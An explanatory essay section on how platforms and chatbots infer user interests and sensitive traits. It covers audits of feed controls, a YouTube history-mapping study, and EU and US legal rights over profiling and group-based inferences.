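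Users who say that the button does nothing can be right despite these results. The accounts pressed it on every matching video, which few people would have the patience to do. Even at 4.75 per cent, a person who watches 200 videos a day would see nine or ten on the unwanted topic, and someone recovering from an eating disorder might reasonably call that a failure. TikTok also hides the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, so many people may not know about it.

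Without such buttons, people could try to replace one topic in their feed by watching videos about another. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes an audit in which accounts got fewer conspiracy videos after watching many that debunked conspiracies. In another audit, accounts balanced a politically one-sided feed by watching mostly videos from the other side. By contrast, a button can remove a topic without adding another.

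TikTok also lets people refresh their feeds and filter out keywords, which the audit didn't test. The new accounts' feeds were strongly personalised within 200 videos, so the effect of a refresh probably wouldn't last long for someone who kept watching the same things. None of this shows whether TikTok changes the category it has inferred, because it could show an account fewer betting videos and still record that its owner is interested in betting.

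### Seeing the profile

Ad preference pages let people see and remove some of their categories. But deleting an interest at Meta may change little, because Meta now treats the interests advertisers choose mostly as suggestions.

Researchers have built fuller displays of people's data. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) showed 14 people who used YouTube every day a map of the viewing histories they had downloaded, typically 20,000 to 40,000 videos each. Software placed similar videos close together, and a language model named and summarised the topics. People could move a slider to see how their interests had changed over the years.

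Nine of the 14 participants found the categories and summaries accurate, and 12 said the map helped them consider whether their viewing matched their interests and goals. One was surprised by how much time they had spent on videos they "didn't really want to watch". Another questioned the category "weight loss", which the tool had inferred from fitness videos. One participant asked whether their own choices or the algorithm had changed the map, but the tool couldn't show which.

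The map showed how a language model interpreted the history, and YouTube's own categories may be quite different. Kondo and colleagues spoke to each person for an hour and didn't check whether anyone's viewing or recommendations changed afterwards. All participants had university degrees, and people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually willing to reflect. Such a map can help people understand their own behaviour, but it gives them no control over the platform's records.

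Chatbots have a similar gap. Some let users read and delete memories saved from earlier conversations, but Monteiro and colleagues distinguish these memories from the model's inferences about the user. In their sick-leave example, a memory page might list the woman's request but not the conclusion that she has a health problem. If she deletes the request, the model could reach the same conclusion from her next question.

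Their participants also wanted different remedies. Some wanted wrong or misleading inferences corrected or removed. Others didn't mind the chatbot holding an accurate inference but wanted to keep it from advertisers and other companies. A delete button doesn't help the second group, because they would have to give up personalisation to get privacy.

### Rights in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests, health or behaviour. Ines can ask the video app for a copy of her personal data, have inaccurate data corrected and object to profiling. If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop. For other purposes, it can sometimes continue if it shows a compelling reason.

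The right to correction works well for a wrong birth date but less well for an inference. If the app has recorded a 70 per cent chance that Ines repairs bicycles, she can't prove the figure wrong by saying that she doesn't, because it already implies that three in ten people with that score don't repair them.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives stronger protection against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Ordering videos in a feed would rarely have such effects. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A company couldn't meet that requirement by giving someone the numbers in an embedding.

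The court has also widened the protection of sensitive data. Article 9 forbids companies from processing data that reveal, for example, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish their partners' names. It held that a name counts as sensitive data if readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In a case about Meta in July 2023, it applied the same approach to records of visits to certain websites and apps. It didn't matter whether the information was correct, or whether Meta was trying to obtain it. In October 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer may be buying for someone else.

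A false inference can therefore be as sensitive as a true one, which fits how platforms work. But it is hard to set a limit, because almost any long viewing history could reveal something about a person's health or politics. A strict reading might require explicit consent for most personalisation. A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 reform package would have protected only data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, but the Commission left this restriction out of the proposal it published that November.

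The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling based on sensitive data, even if users consent, and through any profiling of users they know to be minors. Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling.

The option of an unprofiled feed is of little use if the app keeps switching it off. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that feed easier to reach and to remember the user's choice, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised one. Even a lasting choice affects only the feed from then on. In the X experiment, people who switched off the algorithm still followed the accounts they had found through it. The company can also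 keep the profile for other purposes.

### Rights in the United States

In the United States, rights over profiling come mainly from state laws. These laws mostly allow profiling unless a person opts out, although many require consent for sensitive data. The GDPR instead requires a company to have a legal basis before it profiles anyone.

California's privacy law expressly counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. Californians can therefore ask to see them, and can stop companies from selling their data or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across sites. They can also limit some uses of sensitive data, but only if the company collects the data to infer characteristics about them. The EU court, by contrast, held that Meta's purpose made no difference.

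From January 2027, California will also require many businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit to tell the people affected, and in many cases to let them opt out. Job applicants whom software rejects may get an explanation, but the rules don't treat advertising as a significant decision, so they won't entitle a woman to an explanation of why she never saw a job advertisement.

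Minnesota goes further by letting people question the result of profiling that led to a significant decision, learn the reason for it and, if the data were wrong, have the decision reconsidered. California has made the right to deletion easier to use. Residents can send a single request to every registered data broker instead of having to find hundreds of companies they had never heard of. Brokers had to begin acting on these requests in August 2026.

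### Who can speak for a category?

All these rights belong to individuals, and legal scholars such as Salomé Viljoen argue that individual rights are a poor fit for the problem. A company can apply what it learns about one person to others, as in collaborative filtering.

A lender might study 50,000 customers, all with their consent, and find that people who shop online at night repay their loans less often. It might then charge Ruth, who works night shifts, a higher interest rate. She could ask for her data but would find nothing to correct, because she does shop at three in the morning. Deleting her records after getting the loan would leave the rule in place for other night workers. The harm falls on night workers as a group, and no one person could have prevented it by refusing consent.

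Individual rights have some use. Ruth could demand an explanation, and if enough people did the same, somebody might notice the pattern. But each person would first have to suspect a problem, and would get an answer only about their own case.

Collective rights can be a remedy only if someone exercises them. Night shoppers have no association and don't know that a lender has grouped them. People who know about a category may disagree about who belongs to it. In the Xiaohongshu discussions, some users wanted to protect a women's community, while others, including some women, denied that gender should decide who belonged. A representative who asked the platform to keep men out would have represented only some of these users.

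European law partly solves the problem, because the GDPR lets countries authorise non-profit bodies to bring complaints without instructions from anyone affected. In April 2022 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case that German consumer organisations had brought against Meta, that such a body need not name an individual victim in advance and that identifying a group of affected people can be enough. A consumer association could therefore act for Ruth before she knew anything was wrong, although she would have no say in which association acted or what it asked for.

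The association would still have to discover the group. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. They might find groups that outsiders couldn't see, but the Act doesn't cover a lender like Ruth's.

Regulators can also set limits on outcomes, as in Meta's housing settlement, so that nobody needs to complain. But somebody has to decide which groups to compare. The settlement covered only sex and estimated race, not, for example, whether night workers saw fewer advertisements for flats. A cluster in an embedding might not even have a name that a regulator could use to list it.
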